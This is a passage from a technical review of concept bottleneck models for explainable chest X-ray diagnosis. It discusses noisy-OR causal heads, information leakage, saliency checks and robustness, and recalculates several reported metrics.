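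*Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*, a 2025 revision, introduced the name ClinicXAI. It also reported that ClinicXAI withstood adversarial attacks (small pixel changes designed to alter a prediction) better than the black box did.

### Six diagnoses and a rival without a radiologist

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) describes XpertXAI, which extends the method to six labels: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). XpertXAI uses 35,893 pairs of X-rays and reports, and 17 concepts that a radiologist listed in about 20 minutes.

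The main alternative, XCB, does not require a list of concepts chosen in advance. In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) trained two concept models side by side, one on X-rays and one on their reports. Each model predicts the diagnosis from a small set of on-or-off concepts, and a penalty pushes the two sets to agree. This favors concepts detectable in both the image and the text. Each concept is named after the words that most influence it in the text model, and only the image model is used on new patients.

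Rafferty and colleagues measured how well each method's explanations matched the concepts in the reports. They also tested CXR-LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes reports. The last column shows F1 recalculated from the precision and recall they list.

| Method | Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 as listed | F1 recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-LLaVA | A written report | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.527 |
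| XCB | Top five concepts | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.696 |
| XpertXAI | Top two concepts | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.823 |

Averaging over patients or concepts can't explain the mismatch, because an average of F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the averaged precision and recall. XpertXAI leads either way, but the test favors it because it was trained on the same 17 concepts that the test counts, whereas XCB learned its own. XpertXAI's shorter explanation also makes high precision easier. If a report mentions two findings, at most 40% of a list of five can be right. A longer list should make high recall easier, but XpertXAI was slightly ahead on recall too.

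For the diagnosis, the team reports an F1 of 0.866 for XpertXAI, 0.792 for XCB and 0.740 for the black box. The black box's figure can't be right under the usual definition of F1, which always lies between precision and recall. Its precision was 0.555 and its recall 0.731, which give an F1 of 0.631.

A radiologist also rated explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with suspected cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heatmaps mostly scored 0. XCB often scored 2 or 3 on the cancer images but did worse on healthy ones, where it tended to name findings that weren't there. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy image and on most of the cancer images. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

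The same radiologist probably grouped the concepts and rated the explanations, since Rafferty and colleagues refer to "our expert radiologist" in both roles. The perfect score on healthy images is also puzzling, because XpertXAI explains each image with its two highest-scoring concepts, and only one of the 17, "unremarkable", describes a healthy chest. Every explanation of a healthy X-ray should therefore have included a sign of disease, unless the program left out concepts with low scores.

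### Modeling the disease as the cause

Most label heads predict a diagnosis from findings, but in a patient, the disease causes the findings. Pneumonia, for example, fills part of a lung, which produces an opacity (a white area) on the X-ray. The team's third model, XpertCausal, treats findings as effects of disease. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* explains that expert systems from around 1990 did this too, but they could not learn to detect findings in images. XpertCausal gets its findings from an InceptionV3 concept predictor.

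The model describes each finding with a formula called a noisy-OR:

P(finding k is present) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × Πⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ),

where the product runs over the diseases j that the patient has. The strength ηⱼₖ is the probability that disease j causes finding k. The leak λₖ is the probability that the finding appears for some other reason (this λ is unrelated to the ones in earlier formulas). A finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

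Suppose opacities have a leak of 0.05, a strength of 0.3 for cardiac failure and a strength of 0.4 for pneumonia. A patient with both diseases has opacities with probability

1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.60.

To make a diagnosis, XpertCausal reverses the formula with Bayes' rule. For each combination of diseases y, it multiplies the probability of the observed findings c by the share of training patients who had that combination, then divides by the total over all combinations:

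P(y | c) = P(c | y) P(y) / Σ P(c | y′) P(y′).

With so few diseases, the program can go through every combination of them. In the invented example below, 10% of patients have cardiac failure and 20% have pneumonia, independently of each other. The last column adds the finding of an enlarged heart, which has a leak of 0.05, a strength of 0.7 for cardiac failure and no link to pneumonia.

| Diseases | Probability before the X-ray | Chance of opacities | Probability given opacities | Probability given opacities and an enlarged heart |
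|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Cardiac failure only | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

In this noisy-OR example, opacities raise the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 59%. An enlarged heart then lowers it to 37%, because it makes cardiac failure a more likely cause of the opacities. Statisticians call this "explaining away". A linear head could imitate it by giving an enlarged heart a negative weight for pneumonia, but that weight would also lower the pneumonia score of patients without opacities. In the example, an enlarged heart has no effect on the probability of pneumonia in those patients.

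*Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* (Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) provides independent evidence that the noisy-OR recovers sensible links between diseases and symptoms. The study used phrase matching to find 156 diseases and 491 symptoms in 273,174 emergency department records, then fitted several models and had physicians judge which symptoms each disease could cause. The noisy-OR produced more plausible links than logistic regression, which predicts each disease from the symptoms. The study did not test how well the models diagnosed patients.

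### What the radiologist's links add

XpertCausal has 11 concepts and six labels, which makes 66 possible links. A radiologist marked 10 as strong and 11 as weak, and the model fixes the other 45 at zero. The team compared it with XpertXAI, a black-box model and a version that could learn all 66 links from the data. They used 40,083 X-rays, split into training, validation and test sets.

| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
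|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same model, all links learned | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Black box (InceptionV3) | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

XpertCausal's predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by less than one percentage point on average. This is useful but doesn't show that the model can distinguish patients with a condition from those without it, since a model that gave every patient the average probability would also have a gap near zero.

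The team attributes the gain over XpertXAI to causal structure, but the type of head may explain part of it. XpertXAI's decision tree learns from concept labels of 0 and 1, so it will usually split each concept at 0.5. It then treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, which discards information that could improve AUROC. Because the three concept models use the same concept predictor, a control with a linear head restricted to the radiologist's 21 links would have separated the benefit of the links from the benefit of modeling diseases as causes.

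The version without restrictions learned links that the team calls clinically implausible, such as pneumothorax causing "unremarkable" (strength 0.46) and suspected malignancy causing "unremarkable" (0.34). These links may still describe the reports accurately. In ClinicXAI's phrase list, "normal" counted as a mention of "unremarkable", and a report of pneumothorax may well add that the heart size is normal. If XpertCausal's list works similarly, the model learned which terms radiologists use together, and the restriction stopped this pattern from affecting the diagnosis.

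The unrestricted model learned average strengths of 0.58 for the links the radiologist had rated strong, 0.31 for the weak ones and 0.09 for the rest. It started with equal strengths for every link, so this is good evidence that the radiologist's choices fit the data. XpertCausal's averages of 0.73, 0.10 and 0 are weaker evidence, because it started from the radiologist's ratings and could not add links.

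A study of CT scans supports restricting classifiers to evidence that clinicians consider relevant. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) predicted 221 diagnoses with linear classifiers and ranked observations taken from reports by their importance to each diagnosis. A phrase about calcified arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including urinary tract infection and major depression, probably because it was a sign of age. For 86 diagnoses, the researchers then allowed only observations that clinicians had specified as evidence. This did not reduce accuracy, as the average AUROC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it.

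Restrictions can also exclude real evidence. The Edinburgh team's matrix has no link between malignancy and consolidation, although some lung cancers look like consolidation on an X-ray. One radiologist designed both the matrix and the concepts. The team argues that the concepts are standard findings and that a single radiologist normally writes each report. But a missing link affects every patient whose X-ray the model classifies, not just one patient as a mistake in a report would.

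### The highest scores or the highest contributions

XpertXAI explains a diagnosis by naming the two concepts with the highest scores. These are the findings the concept predictor is most confident about, but the decision tree may not have used either of them. XpertCausal names the concepts that contributed most to the diagnosis. It measures each contribution as a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding is with and without the disease.

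The team doesn't spell out how this works for scores between 0 and 1. A natural choice for a score s is

contribution = s × log(P₁ / P₀) + (1 − s) × log((1 − P₁) / (1 − P₀)),

where P₁ is the probability of the finding with the disease and P₀ the probability without it. The table applies this to an invented patient with suspected lung cancer, using a leak of 0.05 and strengths close to the averages that XpertCausal learned.

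| Concept | Score | Strength for malignancy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.27 |
| Opacities | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Irregular hilum or mediastinum | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.11 |

Ranking the concepts by score gives "mass, opacities", while ranking them by contribution gives "mass, irregular hilum or mediastinum". The team shows a real X-ray with the same pattern. Its report described a mass at the hilum, which XpertCausal's explanation captured and XpertXAI's missed.

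Across the test set, XpertCausal's short explanations included more of the findings in the reports than XpertXAI's did. The concept predictor is trained to predict those findings, but contributions may match the reports better than its highest scores because contributions leave out common findings that have little to do with the diagnosis.

Contributions show more faithfully how the model reached its diagnosis, but scores may be more useful for catching a mistake. XpertCausal lists only concepts that support its prediction. If it wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in a patient with cardiac failure, "enlarged heart" would not appear in the explanation, even if its score were 0.95. A doctor would need to see that score to notice the error.

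### Labels that come from the same report

For some labels, the concept and the diagnosis are nearly the same. XpertXAI has the concept "effusion" for the diagnosis "pleural effusion", and its only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart". The label head can copy these scores. In ClinicXAI, "lung cancer" and "carcinoma" were among the phrases that counted as the concept "mass", so a report containing the diagnosis was also counted as reporting the finding meant to explain it.

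ClinicXAI and XpertXAI took their diagnoses from the labels that come with MIMIC-CXR, which different software had extracted from the reports. XpertCausal's team instead used its own phrase matching to extract both diagnoses and concepts from the same sections of each report, so one extraction error can affect both, as with the "No Finding" labels.

This overlap may favor concept models over a black box. The concepts nearly determine the diagnosis, so the bottleneck loses little information. The concept predictor is also trained on more detailed labels. For a patient with pneumonia, these include whether the report mentioned consolidation or opacities, while the black box is given only the diagnosis. We therefore can't tell from these results how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose if the diagnosis came from a biopsy or a laboratory test.

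The "lung cancer" category in the first two models is MIMIC-CXR's "lung lesion" label, which also covers benign lesions. The team's later name for the category, "suspicious malignancy", is more accurate. Wu and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by taking observations from radiology reports and diagnoses from patients' health records, although diagnosis codes also contain errors.

### A weak black box

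An AUROC of 0.683 is low for a chest X-ray classifier. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), an ordinary DenseNet-121 averaged 0.815 over lung lesion, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. A ResNet-50 averaged 0.720. Larger models do better on MIMIC-CXR, with AUROCs of about 0.93 for pleural effusion and up to 0.97 for pneumothorax in *Med-AR* (2026).

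These comparisons are approximate because the images and labels differ. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the same models' AUROC was about 0.1 higher against labels for the images than against labels from sections of the reports. Even so, XpertCausal's lead of 0.114 over its black box is weak evidence that concept models are more accurate, because a better-trained black box might close the gap or reverse it.

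A test by Alukaev and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also used InceptionV3 on MIMIC-CXR, but for the simpler task of deciding whether an X-ray showed any disease. Their black box had an F1 of 0.77, slightly higher than an ordinary concept bottleneck model (0.75) and XCB (0.74), whereas XCB scored much higher than the black box in the Edinburgh comparison.

All the scores may also be somewhat higher than they would be for new patients. For XpertCausal, the team kept one image from each examination to prevent overlap between the training and test sets. But many patients in MIMIC-CXR had several examinations, so images of the same patient could still appear in both sets.

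### Correction and removal with a noisy-OR head

The team did not test correction or removal on XpertCausal. They could easily have tested correction, since the reports supply a value for every concept on every test image. The result would probably have looked good whatever the model had learned, because the corrected concepts would come from the same text as the diagnosis. A more informative test would have a radiologist correct the concepts from the image alone and take the diagnosis from another source.

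Removing a concept takes more care than with a linear head, because a score of zero means that the finding is absent, which is evidence against every disease that could cause it. In the example with opacities and no information about the heart, the probability of pneumonia was 59%. Setting the score for opacities to zero lowers it to 13%, while leaving opacities out of the calculation returns it to 20%, its value before the X-ray. A removal test that used zeros would therefore overstate how much the diagnosis depended on the opacities.

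## Whether a concept score measures the finding it names

A concept predictor can match its labels almost perfectly while using the wrong part of the image. If enlarged hearts and pacemakers always appear together in a dataset, a model that detects only pacemakers will score both concepts correctly. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues looked for this problem in pictures of playing cards and then in chest X-rays.

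### Playing cards and chest X-rays

The main card pictures showed three cards on a random background, and each concept was the presence of a particular card, such as the four of clubs. Furby and colleagues compared three sets of 10,000 pictures.

- **Random cards:** any three of the 52 cards.
- **Poker cards:** three cards that form a hand in Three Card Poker, such as a pair or a flush. The label head had to name the hand.
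- **Fixed hands:** 11 cards in six fixed combinations. Every flush, for example, consisted of the four, six and nine of diamonds.

For each concept, the researchers traced the score back through the network to the pixels that had raised it. They then measured what share of this positive relevance fell on the named card. If the relevance were spread evenly over the three cards, each would get about a third.

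The concept predictors were about 99.9% accurate on all three sets, but their relevance maps differed. The share of relevance on the named card was highest for random cards and a little lower for poker cards. With fixed hands, the model reliably located only the four of clubs and the four of spades. The maps for the five of clubs also highlighted that card, but so did the maps for the other two cards in its hand, so they aren't evidence that the model had located it.

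The model could confuse cards without increasing its training loss. The six and nine of diamonds appeared only in the flush, so their labels were identical in every picture. A predictor that detects the six and uses the same score for the nine has the same loss as one that detects both cards, and testing on the same kind of pictures can't reveal the difference. The four of clubs appeared with different cards in two hands, so no other single card could stand in for it. But the model failed to locate the four of diamonds even though it also appeared in two hands.

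For chest X-rays, Furby and colleagues used CheXpert and the same "No Finding" task as Chauhan and colleagues. They compared the maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. Most of the example maps highlighted a plausible region, but the map for consolidation lay over the wrong lung, and the one for an enlarged heart fell mostly outside the outline.

At best, just over 20% of a concept's positive relevance fell inside the outlines. This figure is hard to interpret without the size of each outline. A map that spread relevance evenly would put 15% of it inside an outline covering 15% of the image, so 20% could be good for a small nodule but close to chance for a large effusion. The paper doesn't compare the relevance inside the outlines with the share of the image they cover.

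The results were clearer in a second version of the data, where the researchers kept only combinations in which the same three, four or five findings always appeared together. The model produced nearly the same map for every finding. For one X-ray, it scored lung opacity at 0.935, pleural effusion at 0.936 and support devices at 0.937. The AUROC for all three was 0.998, higher than in the ordinary version, where effusion reached 0.93. The concept scores became more accurate because the model no longer had to distinguish the findings.

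Saliency maps are an imperfect way to check this, as the earlier comparison of Grad-CAM with radiologists showed. A more direct method is to alter part of the image and see which concept scores change. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with photographs of the retina, then fitted a simpler model to predict the changes in the scores. Concepts from a medical segmentation model matched the right regions better than concepts from a vision-language model did, although the vision-language model's score for blood vessels responded more faithfully to the alterations. The simpler model explained about 85% of the variation in the segmentation model's responses, but a score that depends on the wrong region can be just as predictable.

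### Noisy concept labels

Furby and colleagues concluded that concept predictors need both accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts. Their own X-ray labels came from software that reads reports, and the paper is inconsistent about findings without a label. These are treated as absent in one passage and as present in two others.

The difference could be large. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 20 describe a lung lesion, 30 rule one out and 950 don't mention lesions. If those 950 blanks count as present, 970 X-rays have a positive label, and perhaps 20 of those labels are right. The model would learn to predict whether the radiologist ruled out a lesion.

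The AUROC for "lung lesion" was about 0.13, far worse than chance. Labels like these might explain that, but so could a low score for a single patient with a lesion, because the test set had only 202 X-rays and some concepts had one positive case or none.

### A precise definition of leakage

A score can also go wrong by carrying too much information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, I(a, b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Concept i leaks information about the diagnosis y if its predicted score ĉᵢ is more informative than its true value cᵢ:

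I(ĉᵢ, y) > I(cᵢ, y).

Their concepts-task leakage score, CTL, divides the excess by H(y), the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anyone sees the concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

A companion score, ICL, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts by measuring how much more information their predicted scores share than their true values do.

In this invented example, 100 patients have chest X-rays. Half have pneumonia, and none have a pacemaker. The model has one concept, "pacemaker". Its scores are all close to zero but tend to be slightly higher when the lungs look hazy.

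| | Pacemaker score 0.01 | Pacemaker score 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 10 patients | 40 patients |
| Normal | 40 patients | 10 patients |

At a threshold of 0.5, the concept prediction is 100% accurate. The concept's true value is 0 for every patient, so it provides no information about pneumonia and I(c, y) = 0. Knowing the score reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the CTL is 0.28. A label head with the logit 140s − 2.8 turns a score s of 0.03 into an 80% probability of pneumonia and a score of 0.01 into a 20% probability. It diagnoses 80 of the 100 patients correctly from the score alone.

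Suppose a radiologist corrects every pacemaker score to its true value, 0. The logit becomes −2.8 for every patient, so the model classifies them all as normal and accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The corrections remove the trace of information about haziness that the head had been using.

Removing the concept also sets its score to 0, so accuracy falls by the same 30 points. This shows that the head depends on the "pacemaker" score, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model diagnoses pneumonia from pacemakers. Removal deletes all the information in a score, including information about things other than the finding it names.

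### Two demonstrations from 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models with only one concept each on the knee X-rays used by Koh and colleagues. A single finding, such as a bone spur in one place, should predict the overall grade poorly. The table shows errors averaged over the ten single-concept models.

| Input to the label head | Error with one concept (RMSE) | Error with all ten (RMSE) |
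|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Scores, independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Scores, sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Scores, joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |

With joint training, one concept score predicted the grade much better than the true value of that concept did, and almost as well as ten scores together. Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training, which rewards the concept predictor for passing on information about the grade. They considered scores from the sequential models similar to the true values, but those scores predicted the grade with lower error for nine of the ten concepts, so they may also have contained a little extra information.

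In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left all fours and fives out of the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the concept predictor first, without the odd and even labels, and then trained a head on its scores. The head was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

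The scores were useful because they reflect how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5. A 9, for instance, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. These differences preserve some information about the image's shape, which the head can learn from.

The same researchers then used meaningless concepts. They divided the space of possible images at random and used the side an image fell on as a concept.

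| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true 0/1 values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%. A long enough list of concepts can therefore carry most of the information in an image, whatever the concepts are.

### How much a model leaks

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic pictures of colored shapes, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. When the researchers set all the concepts to their true values, one model's accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

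They validated CTL by comparing it with the accuracy that models lost through leakage. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for skin lesions, the only medical image dataset, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy.

Leakage increased when training gave the concept labels little weight, and when the head received logits instead of probabilities. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when they used a linear head for a nonlinear task. Chest X-ray models often have both a short list of concepts and a linear head.

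A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores were therefore unlikely to carry extra information, but they also didn't explain the prediction.

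Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. If the model is still accurate, it must get the class from something other than the concepts. The paper reports strong leakage in a label-free concept model, whose head picked up class information from the continuous scores. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use trained classifiers to estimate the extra information. Their results depended on the type of classifier, and they tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

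### Random words and labels from foundation models

CTL requires the true value of each concept, and the GPT-4 pipelines in Yan et al. and Alam et al. don't have these labels. A simpler control, which doesn't need them, is to replace the concept list with irrelevant words, retrain the head and see how much accuracy remains.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two lists of irrelevant concepts, one of terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and one of random strings. At least one of the four vision-language models it examines gave high scores to irrelevant concepts as well as relevant ones.

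Yan and colleagues came close to this test when they used a deliberately bad prompt to generate irrelevant phrases. If their six diagnoses were equally common, guessing would score about 17%. The proper list would then beat guessing by 47 points, and the irrelevant phrases would beat it by 39. Alam and colleagues reported no such control, although they especially needed one because their encoders were trained separately.

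A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can also label the concepts in each training image. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with experts' labels on three datasets. They gave every model the experts' list of concepts, so a poor list couldn't explain a poor result.

The labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts'. Many models predicted the right class from low-quality concepts, and accurate concept scores could still have other faults, such as leakage.

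To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted scores, then repeat this, adding more concepts each time. The least relevant concepts should barely help either classifier. If the classifier trained on predicted scores does better, those scores must contain information beyond the concepts' true values. The final measure averages this advantage across the repetitions and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

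### Noise, blur and altered images

A concept score should also change little when an image is altered but the finding stays visible. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three concept models on everyday photographs and bird images, adding noise, blur and eight other kinds of damage at five levels of severity. All three models compute their concept scores from CLIP's image vectors.

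At the highest severity, the damaged image's vector had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the original's, but the explanations changed far more. The highest-scoring concept was different for 82–91% of the everyday photographs and 89–100% of the birds, depending on the model. Because there were thousands of concepts, some of these changes could be swaps between near-synonyms, but on average fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed the same. Accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 70–75% to 27–35%.

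Rescaling contributed to the instability. In one model, the score of an important concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058 when pixels dropped out of a picture of a cockatoo. The concept's scores on clean images typically varied by only 0.00003, so rescaling turned this small drop into a fall from 4.4 to 1.6 standard deviations above the concept's average, and the model misclassified the bird as an egret. The chest X-ray models that stretch a narrow range of similarities to between 0 and 1 could be fragile for the same reason, though the study included no X-rays.

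Some concepts were much more stable than others. Keeping only the most stable ones and retraining the head raised accuracy on moderately damaged images by 0.7–1.3 points for everyday photographs and 1.8–9.5 points for birds. Random subsets of the same size never helped. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points for most models and by 1.6 for one.

Whether a bottleneck makes a classifier more robust depends on how the image changes. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard classifier with a post-hoc concept model built on the same type of network, using an image generator to make two kinds of change. For geometric changes, they added noise to the generator's internal code, which alters the image gradually. For semantic changes, they switched named concepts on or off before generating the image.

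On bird images, the concept model changed its prediction more often than the other model at every strength of both kinds of change. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant only when the researchers switched five concepts. On an easier set of ten classes, neither model's predictions changed much. Under deliberate attacks, the concept model was more robust to geometric changes but less robust to semantic ones.

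A longer concept list didn't consistently help either. At the largest semantic change, the concept model with 27 concepts was slightly more stable than the standard model (9.29% of predictions changed, against 9.42%), but the one with 36 was slightly less stable (3.11% against 2.65%). The researchers conclude that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity without consistently reducing it. They tested only generated images and post-hoc concept models.

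### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. In the pacemaker example, every score becomes 0, which removes the leak but leaves the model unable to diagnose anyone. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models that round this way. But each rounded score can still leak up to one bit, which is how Mahinpei and colleagues got 78% accuracy from 100 meaningless concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc limit and proposes training each score to keep only the information that predicts its concept.

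Limiting leakage can severely reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, was 47.6% accurate. A model whose head also received 500 unnamed inputs from the image reached 73.3%, with nearly the same concept AUROC.

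To keep this side channel from weakening corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss:

diagnosis loss( f(true concept values, unnamed inputs), y ).

The head then has to predict well after someone has corrected every concept, so it learns to use the concepts and to take from the other inputs only the information the concepts lack. Corrections improved this model's predictions. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each class were also among the independent model's five largest, compared with 2.0 without the extra term.

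Espinosa Zarlenga calls this "benign leakage" and argues that a less accurate model with the same incomplete concepts explains no more. But comparing the five largest weights leaves out 500 smaller ones, which together can outweigh them. The model was right about at least a quarter of the birds that the independent model got wrong, and much of that gain presumably came through the unnamed inputs.

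In chest X-rays, those inputs could include the patient's age or the hospital's scanner. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. In the reversed-age test by Yan and colleagues, the predictions of the post-hoc concept model, which had a side channel, still followed age most of the time. Parisini and colleagues are stricter about incomplete concept lists: they consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based model if no head can predict the diagnosis well from the true concepts and no further concept labels are available.

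Unnamed inputs also don't reliably learn the missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task that depended on three independent concepts, named two of them, and left one unnamed input available for the third. Across repeated runs, the unnamed input predicted the missing concept with an average AUROC of 0.4, and the two named scores still contained some information about it.

Making the scores uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem either. If a takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and b = a², their correlation is zero, yet a determines b. When Mahinpei and colleagues tested a model that removes correlations between concepts, they could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

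Spatial grounding ties each concept to a place in the image. VLG-CBM, one of the models Debole and colleagues tested, uses an object detector to draw a box around each concept and discards low-confidence detections. It can also be trained on images cropped to the boxes, which leaves less background for it to use. For chest X-rays, this would require either a detector that can find consolidation or a blunted costophrenic angle, or radiologists to outline them. Boxes improve the concept labels, but the concept predictor may still respond to something outside the box.

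Another remedy, suggested by the random cards, is to train the concept predictor on images where the concepts occur in many combinations. Furby and colleagues could do this separately from training the head, with little loss of accuracy. With independent training, the model classified 99.2% of poker hands correctly when its concept predictor had been trained on random cards and 99.4% when it had been trained on poker hands. With sequential training, the figures were 97.5% and 98.8%.

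Researchers can't randomly assign findings to patients. A hospital could instead collect more X-rays with unusual combinations of findings. Giving extra weight to the few such X-rays it already has, as CBDebug does, would cost less but could make training unstable.
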